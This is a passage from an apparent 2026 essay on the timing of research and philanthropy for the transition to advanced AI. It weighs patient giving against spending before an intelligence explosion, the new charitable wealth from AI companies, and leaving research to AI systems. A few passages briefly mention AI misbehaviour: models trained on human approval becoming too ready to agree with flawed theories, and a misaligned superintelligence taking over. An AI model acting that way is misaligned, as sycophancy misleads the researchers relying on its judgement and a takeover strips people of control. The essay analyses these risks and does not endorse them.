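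For Hanson, the main question is how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. If AI will arrive in a single jump, with the same chance every year and an average wait of 200 years, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. Hanson agrees that this is high enough to justify doing something. But if progress consists of many small steps and the first half took 70 years, the second half is very unlikely to take five. Hanson thinks small steps are the norm. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the most cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of the field's citations. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he asks why people who reject foom still consider early work on controlling AI urgent.

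Hanson would still keep a small number of people, perhaps 10 to 100, on the problem. They would think in general terms about what might go wrong and watch for signs that more people should join them.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the best-known version of the objection in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015). He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that nobody had even landed on Mars.

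The comparison does not apply to all research on the transition. In the same 2015 interview, Ng called job losses the bigger worry, and in a 2017 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business he complained that hype about evil AI was distracting people from that problem. His view supports studying wages before hostile machines and gives economists no reason to wait.

### How the objections look in 2026

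*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that people in 1500 could not have planned how to control twentieth-century organisations, but denies that people today are in a similar position. AI progress has made this reply much stronger. In 2019 Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least another century, and said he would be very surprised if any researcher with broad experience thought it was close. By 2026 most forecasts put it within a few decades, and AI had solved famous problems in mathematics. Ng's suggestion that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away now looks like a very poor guide to planning.

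Hanson's rule about when to build a field may still be sound. But if a field takes about twenty years to grow, as Karnofsky estimated, and the transition comes at Ord's median date of 2038, people needed to start building the field in 2018, a year before Hanson told AI Impacts that it was too early.

Other parts of Hanson's argument have held up better. No small team has suddenly overtaken the rest of the world, and several companies still compete with systems of similar ability. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes an intelligence explosion more plausible. But the speed-up is happening inside a large company with enormous computing resources, while foom as Hanson describes it starts with a team that is tiny by global standards. Hanson was also right that concrete systems make research easier. In 2024, researchers could study how firms used language models, which was impossible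 in 2014. By his standards, many questions about AI are now ready for serious work.

His reliance on competition has a different problem. He points out that people can limit how badly an employer treats them by moving to another one, but this protects workers only as long as some employer needs them. In Restrepo's model, eventually no employer does. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politics could stop protecting people for similar reasons, and neither account depends on foom.

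Hanson could answer that a gradual loss of influence would leave plenty of time to notice and respond. Whether he is right depends on Collingridge's dilemma. Waiting is sensible if the first clear signs appear while people can still act easily, but not if they appear only after companies and governments depend on the new arrangements. Hanson is mostly sceptical that AI will cause large problems whose first clear signs come that late. Researchers can test his view more easily on particular questions, such as AI ownership of companies, than on AI as a whole.

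### Fields, trained people and records

In a 2017 talk, Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, argued for building a research field before transformative AI arrives. He thought things were much more likely to end well if researchers had already worked on it for years, criticised one another's work and attracted some of the best people in policy and machine learning. He compared this with a world in which transformative AI arrives as something of a surprise and few people have spent their careers thinking about it.

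He also had a practical reason for building fields. A funder trying to improve the long-term future cannot repeat the experiment to see what works, but it can at least measure whether a field is growing. But a field can grow around the wrong questions. This could happen, for example, if academics choose topics on which they can impress one another, as Hanson complains they do.

Dewey thought field building would help even if the transition came soon, because doctoral students who already had the right skills could start contributing quickly. He was much less confident about research on strategy and society than about technical safety. Technical researchers could come from existing machine learning departments, but strategy research needed people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and AI, and Dewey knew of no academic discipline that trained them. He admitted that Open Philanthropy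 was not really sure how to build that field.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of research in his field came from things other than the written results. Researchers gain expertise, credibility and contacts, and they train younger colleagues. If he is right, and these benefits last, a project whose findings have only a 30% chance of still applying keeps

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86%

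of its value. Dafoe was trying to build the field, so he had reason to rate these benefits highly. If they make up only 40% of the value, the project still keeps 58%. Those who leave the field or forget what they learned will reduce both figures.

Detailed plans go out of date fastest. Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance was almost certain to fail, because too much would depend on the governments, companies and technology of the time. He compared this to efforts to control nuclear weapons after 1945. He still thought people should try to write such plans, because they would learn enough from writing them to produce a better one when it was needed.

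Concepts last longer because they depend less on who is in power or which company is ahead. Collingridge illustrated his ideas with cases such as high-rise housing and the space shuttle, and people now apply the same ideas to AI.

Researchers have especially good reason to start collecting data early, because they can't go back and take measurements they missed. Hanson used a US government dataset in which people in about 800 occupations rated how automated their jobs were, on a scale of one to five, over roughly 20 years. He found that 25 fairly mundane job features predicted about half the variation in automation, and that this changed little over the period. When a job became more automated, the number of workers and their wages hardly changed. If AI changes these patterns, researchers will be able to tell only because someone recorded them beforehand. The ratings don't separate AI from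 other machines, so they would be more useful if someone started recording that distinction too.

Repeated surveys are useful in the same way. Ord's essay for Forethought describes surveys by Grace and her colleagues, who asked thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The expected wait fell by about 30% in one year, a change that no one could have detected from the 2023 survey alone.

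## Whether later donors will be better or worse placed

Ord pointed out in 2014 that money keeps its value well when nobody can foresee which problems will matter. A donor who doubts that anyone can choose good projects years ahead can therefore invest the money and give away a larger sum later, a strategy called patient philanthropy.

A donor who waits may have more to give, know more about the transition and be able to choose among organisations with a track record. But they will have less time for work that takes years. Other funders will have taken the cheapest opportunities, and governments and companies will have made some of the important decisions. In 2015, two grants totalling $58,010 kept AI Impacts going until September 2016. If the donors had invested that money instead and it had grown tenfold, they would now have about $580,000, a modest grant in a field where hundreds of people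 work. That comparison relies on hindsight, and someone who backed a different obscure field in 2015 might have done better to wait.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell, who worked out much of the theory, starts from the fact that most people are impatient. They would rather have $100 now than next year, even if they will be no richer by then, so borrowers have to pay them to wait. A donor who cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today can collect that payment without minding the delay.

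The Ramsey rule for interest rates, r = ρ + γg + δ, gives the size of the advantage of waiting. The donor's fund grows at the interest rate r. Meanwhile, its potential recipients get richer, so each dollar becomes less useful to them at the rate γg, and each year there is a chance δ that nobody survives to receive anything. Subtracting γg and δ from r leaves ρ, other people's impatience. If ρ is 1% a year, a fund that waits a century does about 2.7 times as much good as one that pays out at once.

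A 1% chance each year that a government seizes the fund or its trustees abandon its purpose is enough to cancel an advantage of 1% a year, and Trammell counts such risks against waiting. A fund's purpose can also become outdated. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young craftsmen, and asked the cities to keep part of it invested for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds held more than $6 million, but demand for the loans had dwindled in the nineteenth century as apprenticeships died out.

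Trammell also studied patient and impatient donors who care about the same cause. The patient donor usually does best to wait until the impatient donors have spent most of their money before giving. That advice is hard to apply to research on the transition in 2026, because most of the other donors' money has yet to arrive.

### Whether the present is unusually influential

Some periods offer much better chances to affect the future than others, and this difference could easily matter more than the return on savings. In a 2019 essay, MacAskill concluded that the present is probably not the most influential time in history. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and without special evidence, any one of those 10,000 centuries is very unlikely to be the most influential. He also thought people get better at influencing the distant future as they learn more. A donor in 1600 who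 wanted to help the people of 2026 might well have paid for missionaries, because people then knew much less about how to help.

Ord and others replied that it is a mistake to start by giving every century the same chance of being the most influential. People who live earlier can affect more people because more come after them. If humanity might destroy itself soon, many later centuries may never happen. The present is also observably unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 10^70 times its present size, so a long history can include only a short period of growth this fast.

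Donors need to know whether a later period, while they can still spend their savings, will be enough better for giving than the present to make up for what is lost by waiting, not which century is the most influential ever. By 2026, MacAskill thought such a period might be only a few years away.

### When waiting pays

Suppose the good that a gift does depends on its share of all the money going to a problem that year. Waiting then pays if

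S × Q > F,

where S is the factor by which the donor's savings grow, F is the factor by which total funding grows, and Q is how much more good the same share does later because donors have learned what works. If savings grow by 7% a year and funding by 5%, a donor should wait even if nobody learns anything. If funding grows by 30% a year, each year's learning has to make the same share about 21% more useful.

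This resembles the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's models, but he counted all the work done by a deadline, and that can reverse the answer. If a government will decide in 2032 how to tax AI companies, it can use studies from both 2027 and 2031, so a large increase in funding in 2031 lowers the value of an extra study from either year by the same amount. The donor should then buy as much research as possible. If savings have grown tenfold and the price of a study has stayed the same, a donor who waits can buy ten times as much, however much other people give.

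The share of a single year's funding is a better guide to opportunities that expire, such as an election or a possible founder who will take a different job if nobody backs them this year.

### Five per cent or half by 2029

In July 2026, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed the timing of large gifts in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode about research still at an early stage. They examined the case that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10- to 100-fold, because markets have not priced in such AI, and should then spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion. On this view, donors need not finish spending before AGI arrives. AI labour would let organisations grow without a long search for staff, and large institutions would adapt slowly to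 the new prices, leaving bargains for donors who moved faster.

Forethought also showed a few outsiders a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its current charitable budget before the end of 2029. One of those outsiders, Manifund, a platform that passes donors' money to new projects, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, arguing that the figure should be more like 30–50%. For a donor with $10 billion, that means giving $3–5 billion by then instead of $500 million. Manifund has an interest in early giving because it handles such gifts, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

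Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. Other donors are preparing to give $100 billion a year, and they and the first donor all hold their money in AI shares. If the first donor waits until the $1 billion has grown tenfold, the others' money will have grown tenfold as well, and the gift will be $10 billion out of $1 trillion, or 1%. The donor's savings will have grown by a factor of 10 but total funding by a factor of 500, so waiting does more good only if the same share of funding achieves more than 50 times as much then as it would now.

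Within that 500, a factor of ten comes from the rise in AI shares and the other factor of 50 from new donors starting to give. The rise in shares cancels out because it lifts everyone's savings equally, so in this model it makes no difference whether AI shares rise tenfold or a hundredfold. MacAskill's high returns favour waiting only if a donor expects to invest better than other donors or wants to pay for work that accumulates, like the studies of how to tax AI companies.

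The returns are open to doubt. For savings to grow tenfold by the end of 2029, they would have to almost double every year. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, so a hundredfold rise would make it worth $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. A smaller company could more easily grow a hundredfold, but picking it in advance is hard. A commenter on Manifund's reply suggested that anyone who could get such returns easily and without much risk should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

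Manifund also thinks that a donor who hands hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment has more or less let AI take over. Manifund would rather spend while people still have power and can direct how AI is used. This is a good objection to waiting until the outcome is settled, but a weaker objection to spending during the intelligence explosion, if that period lasts long enough for people to make grants and correct mistakes.

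Organisations take time to grow, which strengthens Manifund's case. They have to work out what to do and earn the trust of their own staff and of outsiders. Suppose a good organisation can at most double its budget every year. One that spends $1 million in 2026 can spend at most $8 million in 2029. A donor who wants to put $1 billion a year into such organisations by 2029 therefore needs them to be spending a combined $125 million in 2026. Manifund adds that donors need practice too, because going quickly from small gifts to huge ones tends to work badly.

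MacAskill accepts much of this. He thinks gifts that make later giving faster and more effective will often be the best use of money now, and he worries that his whole argument might fail if giving well depends on real-world lessons that AI labour cannot speed up. Manifund thinks most ordinary grants already provide such lessons, so part of the gap between 5% and 50% comes from how many of today's grants each side counts as preparation. MacAskill put current opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replied that Americans would spend $20 billion on the 2026 election alone and probably much more in 2028, and that good leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. The 2026 election took place in November, so funds that waited can no longer influence it.

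The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further, in a passage that a reader quoted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He expects money given late to be nearly useless. In his view, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well, in which case funding will be plentiful and "the points of highest leverage will be gone". His argument leaves out MacAskill's main worry, that people will survive and keep control but still end up with a future far worse than it could have been. If the future without an AI takeover is worth as little as MacAskill estimated in his work with Taylor, late donors may still have plenty to improve, provided they can find out how.

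### How much money is arriving

Nan Ransohoff, who has led climate programmes at the payments company Stripe, drew wide attention to the new money with her May 2026 essay *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July, describes her conclusion that the money could support the equivalent of 100 GiveWells (GiveWell is a charity evaluator) and would arrive faster than anyone could absorb it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive and one of the speakers, thought her figures were roughly reasonable and put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Giving away 10% of that a year would come to $40 billion, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of all charitable giving in the United States.

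The other speaker, the political theorist Rob Reich, warned that the estimate could be far too high or far too low. The rich typically gave away only 1–1.5% of their wealth a year, even during earlier drives to get them to give. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4–6 billion a year. But people who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to give sooner, because fewer causes may need charity later. Reich mentioned $50 billion or even $100 billion a year as an upper estimate, so Manifund's example uses the top of his range.

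Most of the money is still in shares. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States. It held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity, a stake of about 26%, and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

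The stake has probably gained value since. OpenAI was recently seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that price, 26% of the company would be worth $325 billion, although new investors may have reduced the foundation's share.

Its grants are much smaller. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, without setting a deadline. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Approvals were running at an annual rate of about 0.9% of its assets at the end of 2025, slightly below the range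 Reich gave for wealthy people, though 2026 was the foundation's first full year with this much money.

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company sold shares to the public in November, and Anthropic (2026) expected Nasdaq trading to begin on November 19. The sale has since closed and, with a private placement, raised about $119.5 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Each 1% stake a founder holds is therefore worth $15 billion, of which $12 billion would go to charity under the pledge. But a founder could honour the pledge in 2027 or in 2060, and that timing matters more for research on the transition than the percentage given.

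The listing has not yet turned much of this wealth into cash. Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares in the original offering, for just under $2 billion, and the rest of the proceeds went to the company. Employees usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell freely. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, some of these donors will make their first large gifts after that.

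How fast new donors give and what they fund can change the result of Manifund's example. The table below is again based on a tenfold rise in AI shares, which would turn Berger's $400 billion into $4 trillion and the waiting donor's $1 billion into $10 billion. It is also based on existing funders continuing to give $1 billion a year. If the donor gave the $1 billion now, it would be 50% of the year's funding.

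| New donors' giving | Total funding that year | Share supplied by the $10 billion gift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year, all to the transition | $411 billion | 2.4% |
| 10% a year, a tenth of it to the transition | $51 billion | 20% |
| 1% a year, a tenth of it to the transition | $15 billion | 67% |

If giving is slow and interests are broad, a donor who waits ends up with a larger share than one who gives now. In the middle case, the same share would have to do two and a half times as much good for waiting to match giving now, which is possible if donors learn a lot while they wait. The last row looks closest to what the OpenAI Foundation did in 2026. But donors who expect a short wait may give much faster, and many would probably expect one if AI stocks rose tenfold.

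How much a single early donor should give also depends on what the other donors do. If all the donors in Berger's estimate followed MacAskill's advice and gave away 5% by the end of 2029, they would spend around $6 billion a year, several times what MacAskill thought could be spent on good opportunities. At 30–50%, they would spend about $35–60 billion a year. Much of this money would go to medicine, global poverty and other causes.

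### What the new money cannot easily pay for

A new funder has to hire people who can judge proposals before it can give away billions of dollars well. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to make their giving highly effective, spend everything within their lifetimes, and avoid employing a large staff. He thinks they can usually manage only two of the three. One solution is to give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which already have staff. Berger expects new donors to follow such organisations' advice much less than half the time.

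Some of the money may also go unspent after its owners have officially given it to charity. Donor-advised funds are accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the recipients later. American law does not require these accounts to pay anything out, and the firms that run them earn fees on the money that stays invested. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich called them a scandal. Berger was less worried, because they pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that published averages can hide individual accounts that pay out nothing for a lifetime.

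Private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. MacAskill's figure of 5% by the end of 2029 is only about 1.5% a year, so a donor following it through a private foundation would have trouble meeting that rule unless the foundation moved money into donor-advised funds. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it, though Berger suspects that it eventually will. With assets of $167 billion, the foundation would then have to spend more than $8 billion a year.

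Conflicts of interest make the new money harder to use for research on society than for research on disease. An economist who proposes heavier taxes on AI companies, or a lawyer who studies how to break them up, could reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. The foundation and the company also share most of their directors. Even if the foundation never interfered, readers might distrust a favourable report on OpenAI that one of its largest shareholders had paid for. Some groups that assess AI companies will turn down such money to protect their reputations. The same problem affects donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. A small grant from someone with no stake in either company may therefore be more valuable than its size suggests.

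Charity law also prevents much of this money from being spent on elections, which is Manifund's example. American charities may not support or oppose candidates, and the law limits how much they can spend on lobbying. Once a donor has moved shares into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, the proceeds can never pay for a campaign. Individuals can still give to political groups, but without a tax deduction. Donors who expect politics to matter most during the transition therefore need to decide whether to fund it before they move their shares.

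Research on society has a further delay that money does little to shorten. Reich argues that even the richest philanthropist can't provide a successful programme to everyone forever, so the market or, more often, a government has to take it over. A donor who arrives in 2031 can't buy five years of trial results by 2032, which is an example of what Ord calls serial depth.

### Small donors

The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, as Forethought acknowledges in its summary of the conversation. Large donors run out of excellent opportunities. If the best projects can absorb $500 million this year, a donor with $20 billion can put at most 2.5% of it into them and has to save the rest or fund worse projects. Someone with $20,000 can give all of it to the best project they know of, and the last dollar will do about as much good as the first.

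Waiting also makes a small donor's advantages less useful. Someone who gives a researcher $5,000 to finish a paper in 2026 may fill a gap that no large funder has noticed, but with tens of billions of dollars arriving each year, more of those gaps will probably have closed by 2030. Small donors also have an advantage in politics, because American law limits what one person can give directly to a candidate for Congress to $7,000 across the 2026 primary and general elections. A thousand modest donors can therefore give a campaign more in direct gifts than one billionaire can.

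Some small donors should still wait. A student with debts may be able to give far more in ten years, and someone who knows little about the field may learn enough in one year to choose much better.

### Lost intentions and falling shares

People who plan to give later sometimes gradually lose interest or deliberately change their views, which philosophers and donors call value drift. If a donor has a 5% chance of giving up the plan each year, they have a 40% chance of giving it up within ten years. For the growth rule, this is the same as multiplying the savings by 0.6. Over three years the loss is only about 14%, so drift is a much smaller problem for MacAskill's plan than for a fund meant to last a century.

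MacAskill and Davidson discussed ways for donors to bind themselves, such as irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a constitution. A donor-advised fund binds them less, since they can't take the money back but can postpone the gifts forever. A constitution strict enough to stop trustees from drifting from the donor's aims may also stop them from acting on what they learn, as Franklin's trustees found when the craftsmen stopped applying. A constitution would probably work better if it fixed the broad purpose and a final date for spending, and left the choice of projects open.

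Falling share prices could remove the money before anyone gives it away. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion that EconoTimes says was expected earlier, and OpenAI had also lowered its target. A fall would affect most of the new donors at once, which would make it worse for the organisations they support but give an opportunity to any donor who had sold AI shares in time.

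Suppose a donor has $1 billion to give in a year when donors made rich by AI will otherwise give $40 billion. If the $1 billion is also in AI shares, it will make up about 2.4% of total giving whether those shares rise tenfold or lose 90% of their value, because all the donors' money rises and falls together. If it is in government bonds, it will make up only 0.25% after the rise but 20% after the fall. If the rise and the fall are equally likely, the bonds will supply about 10% of total giving on average, four times as much as the AI shares would, even though the shares' expected value is about five times their current value.

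One reason still to hold AI shares is that they will probably do best if the transition is close, which may also be when money for research on it does the most good. For AI shares to be the better choice in this example, a given proportion of funding would have to do at least eight times as much good after the rise as after the fall. MacAskill might well accept a number like that, but someone who expects the best opportunities to come before the explosion should not, and would do better to sell some shares and start giving. Selling would be harder for the OpenAI Foundation than for most donors, because nearly all its assets are in one private company and a large sale could lower the price of its remaining shares.

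## Whether to leave the research to later AI systems

MacAskill's argument for saving money assumes that AI labour will soon be cheap and good at research. If that includes research on the transition, researchers as well as donors have a reason to wait.

Suppose a study of how to tax AI companies would take one person two years and cost $300,000. Suppose also that the field has 500 researchers and that AI later multiplies its research capacity by 100, the level *Which questions can't we punt* uses to mark the end of the early period. The field could then do 50,000 researcher-years of work every year, so already having the study would save about 21 minutes. If AI labour cost a hundredth as much as human labour, it would save $3,000.

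The study is therefore worth doing only if its benefits before AI could replace it exceed its cost. If governments would gain $100,000 a year from having the answer, and AI could produce it six years from now, the study would give them four extra years of use, worth $400,000. If AI could produce it in four years, they would gain only $200,000, and the study would not be worth doing. Short timelines can therefore be a reason not to start a study, although people usually treat them as a reason to hurry.

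This comparison leaves out mistakes with lasting effects. A government that taxes AI companies badly for four years may lose more than four years of revenue if the companies use the time to become too powerful to tax.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the case for waiting. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, they see little point in paying more people to search for drug candidates by hand, because the later work will far exceed theirs. But they think many other problems can't wait, mainly because AI will speed up invention much more than it speeds up people.

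William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year while the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in total research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched the human total, or about ten-millionfold in a decade.

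That leaves a wide margin, but extra thinking helps only where it can replace waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computing and other fast fields could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. They worry largely about this uneven progress. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If technology sped up tenfold but people did not, it would be like living through the original century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

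Their ten challenges also include one group locking in its values, races that reward recklessness, damage to public reasoning, sharing new wealth, and problems nobody has foreseen.

### Problems that will not wait

A sceptic can accept all this and still want to work only on alignment. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will take over and the other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can solve them.

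MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some problems will arrive before AI is capable enough to help solve them. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. More advanced AI could not then restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

Some opportunities will also close. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. The United States and China might also agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will build it first, but once one side has won, it has little reason to share. Before then, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. The two are equal on average,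 but most governments would probably dislike a gamble that size.

Institutions also take time. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials need years to learn a subject, and presidents and chief executives usually stay in office for years. Research on nanotechnology can more easily wait, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to come late in the intelligence explosion, though they would still like a few people to develop expertise in it.

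These tests support early action more strongly than early research. Preventing a coup may require laws on military AI and audits for secret loyalties, and a good lobbyist might contribute more to those than another paper would. Research has to come first when nobody yet knows what to ask for. If a treaty conference opens in 2028 and diplomats need a year to agree on their country's position, researchers must finish studying the terms in 2027, and research done by AI in 2029 would come too late.

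### Giving later systems a better start

Early work can also make later AI research more useful. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes preparing AI to do "macrostrategy", research on big-picture questions such as which institutions digital beings should have. This would include collecting training data, writing tests, building software and teaching human managers to get the most from AI researchers. Forethought thinks this could make good AI macrostrategy available three to six months sooner.

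In the tax example, AI does 12,500 researcher-years of work in three months, as much as 500 people would do in 25 years. But most of that work would otherwise be done three months later. If a government made its decision three months after AI would have arrived anyway, it could draw on twice as much AI research as it otherwise could. If it decided after two years, it would have only an eighth more.

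Officials also have to be able to use the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Anyone who wants to leave the research to AI should therefore want governments to fix their purchasing and security rules first.

Unfinished human research might help too. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, defends work on alignment theory that would take people decades to make practical on their own. If researchers have worked out what they are trying to explain and where they are stuck, they can ask later AI systems to continue. Otherwise they have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The same reasoning could apply to a half-finished theory about which transfers of power to AI are hard to undo.

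Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on Vladimir_Nesov's post, agreed that a half-finished paper was probably better than nothing but thought short timelines made such work about ten times less useful. The researchers could work on policy or the safety of existing systems instead. They also have a motive to believe that their unfinished theories will matter. If a theory is wrong, giving it to AI systems could entrench the error.

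Suppose a human research agenda leads AI systems to move 500 researcher-years of work to the question it ranks first. If a good agenda gains as much as a bad one loses, handing it over is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be good than bad, which is hard to achieve in a young field. AI systems capable of doing the research might notice a bad theory, but companies train them partly on human approval, which can make them too ready to agree. Researchers could lower the risk by handing over several competing theories, with the best objections to each.

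### Judging the results

Someone has to decide whether to believe the results of research done by AI systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work on alignment, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He is less confident about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it, though he expects automated experiments to help a great deal with automating that work too.

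A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* wrote that ordinary science depends more on conceptual work than Carlsmith allows. The commenter had tried to look up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different numbers. Even a factual question like this can require judgement about what each experiment measured.

In research on society, some answers are easier to check than others. An economist can compare an AI system's estimate of last year's job losses with payroll records. Nobody can check a forecast of employment in 2040 until then, although a system that had done well on thousands of one-year forecasts would deserve some trust. No data will settle whether a way of sharing income is fair.

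Forethought expects AI to keep lagging in philosophy and strategy because correct answers to train on are hard to produce, few people can grade the attempts competently, and existing texts contain few examples of great strategic thinking. Oesterheld and colleagues have collected conceptual arguments with ratings from thoughtful people, but Forethought thinks useful training would probably need dozens of times more human evaluations.

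The quantity of work will also be a problem. If 500 people had to judge 50,000 researcher-years of AI work a year, each would be responsible for 100 researcher-years. AI could do most of the checking, but people would still have to decide which checks to trust. Doing research now is one way to learn how to decide this, so a study that saves AI only 21 minutes of work may be worth more for what the researcher learned than for the time it saves.

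AI also can't speed up evidence that takes years to appear, such as the results of an income-sharing trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulations could replace some experiments, even in the social sciences. But researchers would first have to test those simulations against real behaviour, and there is little data on how whole populations behave when nobody needs their work. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes a similar finding from its research on AGI, that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

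### How much research AI already does

The best evidence comes from AI companies' own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Models from one company may make the same mistakes about what counts as leading a project, so an outside check would be useful. But if Anthropic used the same method throughout, rating errors are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

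The 26% of the work that Claude leads may understate how much AI speeds up research. If that 26% took no time and people did the remaining 74% at the same speed as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR estimated a doubling, with a range that *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). AI probably also speeds up a good deal of the work that people still lead.

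Mowshowitz also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that governments agree in advance on when to treat the intelligence explosion as under way, such as when AI does half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's 26% measures something slightly different, but it is close enough to make the choice of measure urgent. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is the US government's database of occupations, which Hanson used in his study of automation.

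Other evidence suggests fast but uneven progress. OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The system can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still described the performance of the company's coding agents as uneven.

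Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test is more relevant to research on society than a coding test, because deciding what to look into next is a large part of any research. But the test covered AI research, where an experiment can often show within days whether a choice was sensible.

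According to the same article, the length of tasks that AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated the seven-month trend and expected AI to automate many month-long intellectual tasks within three to six years. At four months per doubling, the same progress would take about 1.7 to 3.4 years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these trends are becoming harder to follow because AI's abilities are getting harder to measure.

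Evidence from the social sciences is more about how often researchers use AI than about how good its work is. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Of those surveyed, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves. Adoption may have been low because the agents were not good enough, or just because academics are slow to change their habits.

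The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on updating old scientific programs. The agents could update the programs, but much of the scientists' work moved from writing code to verifying results. If economics follows the same pattern, AI will take over cleaning data and running regressions before it can be trusted to judge what the results mean for policy.

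### Distant stars and staff pledges

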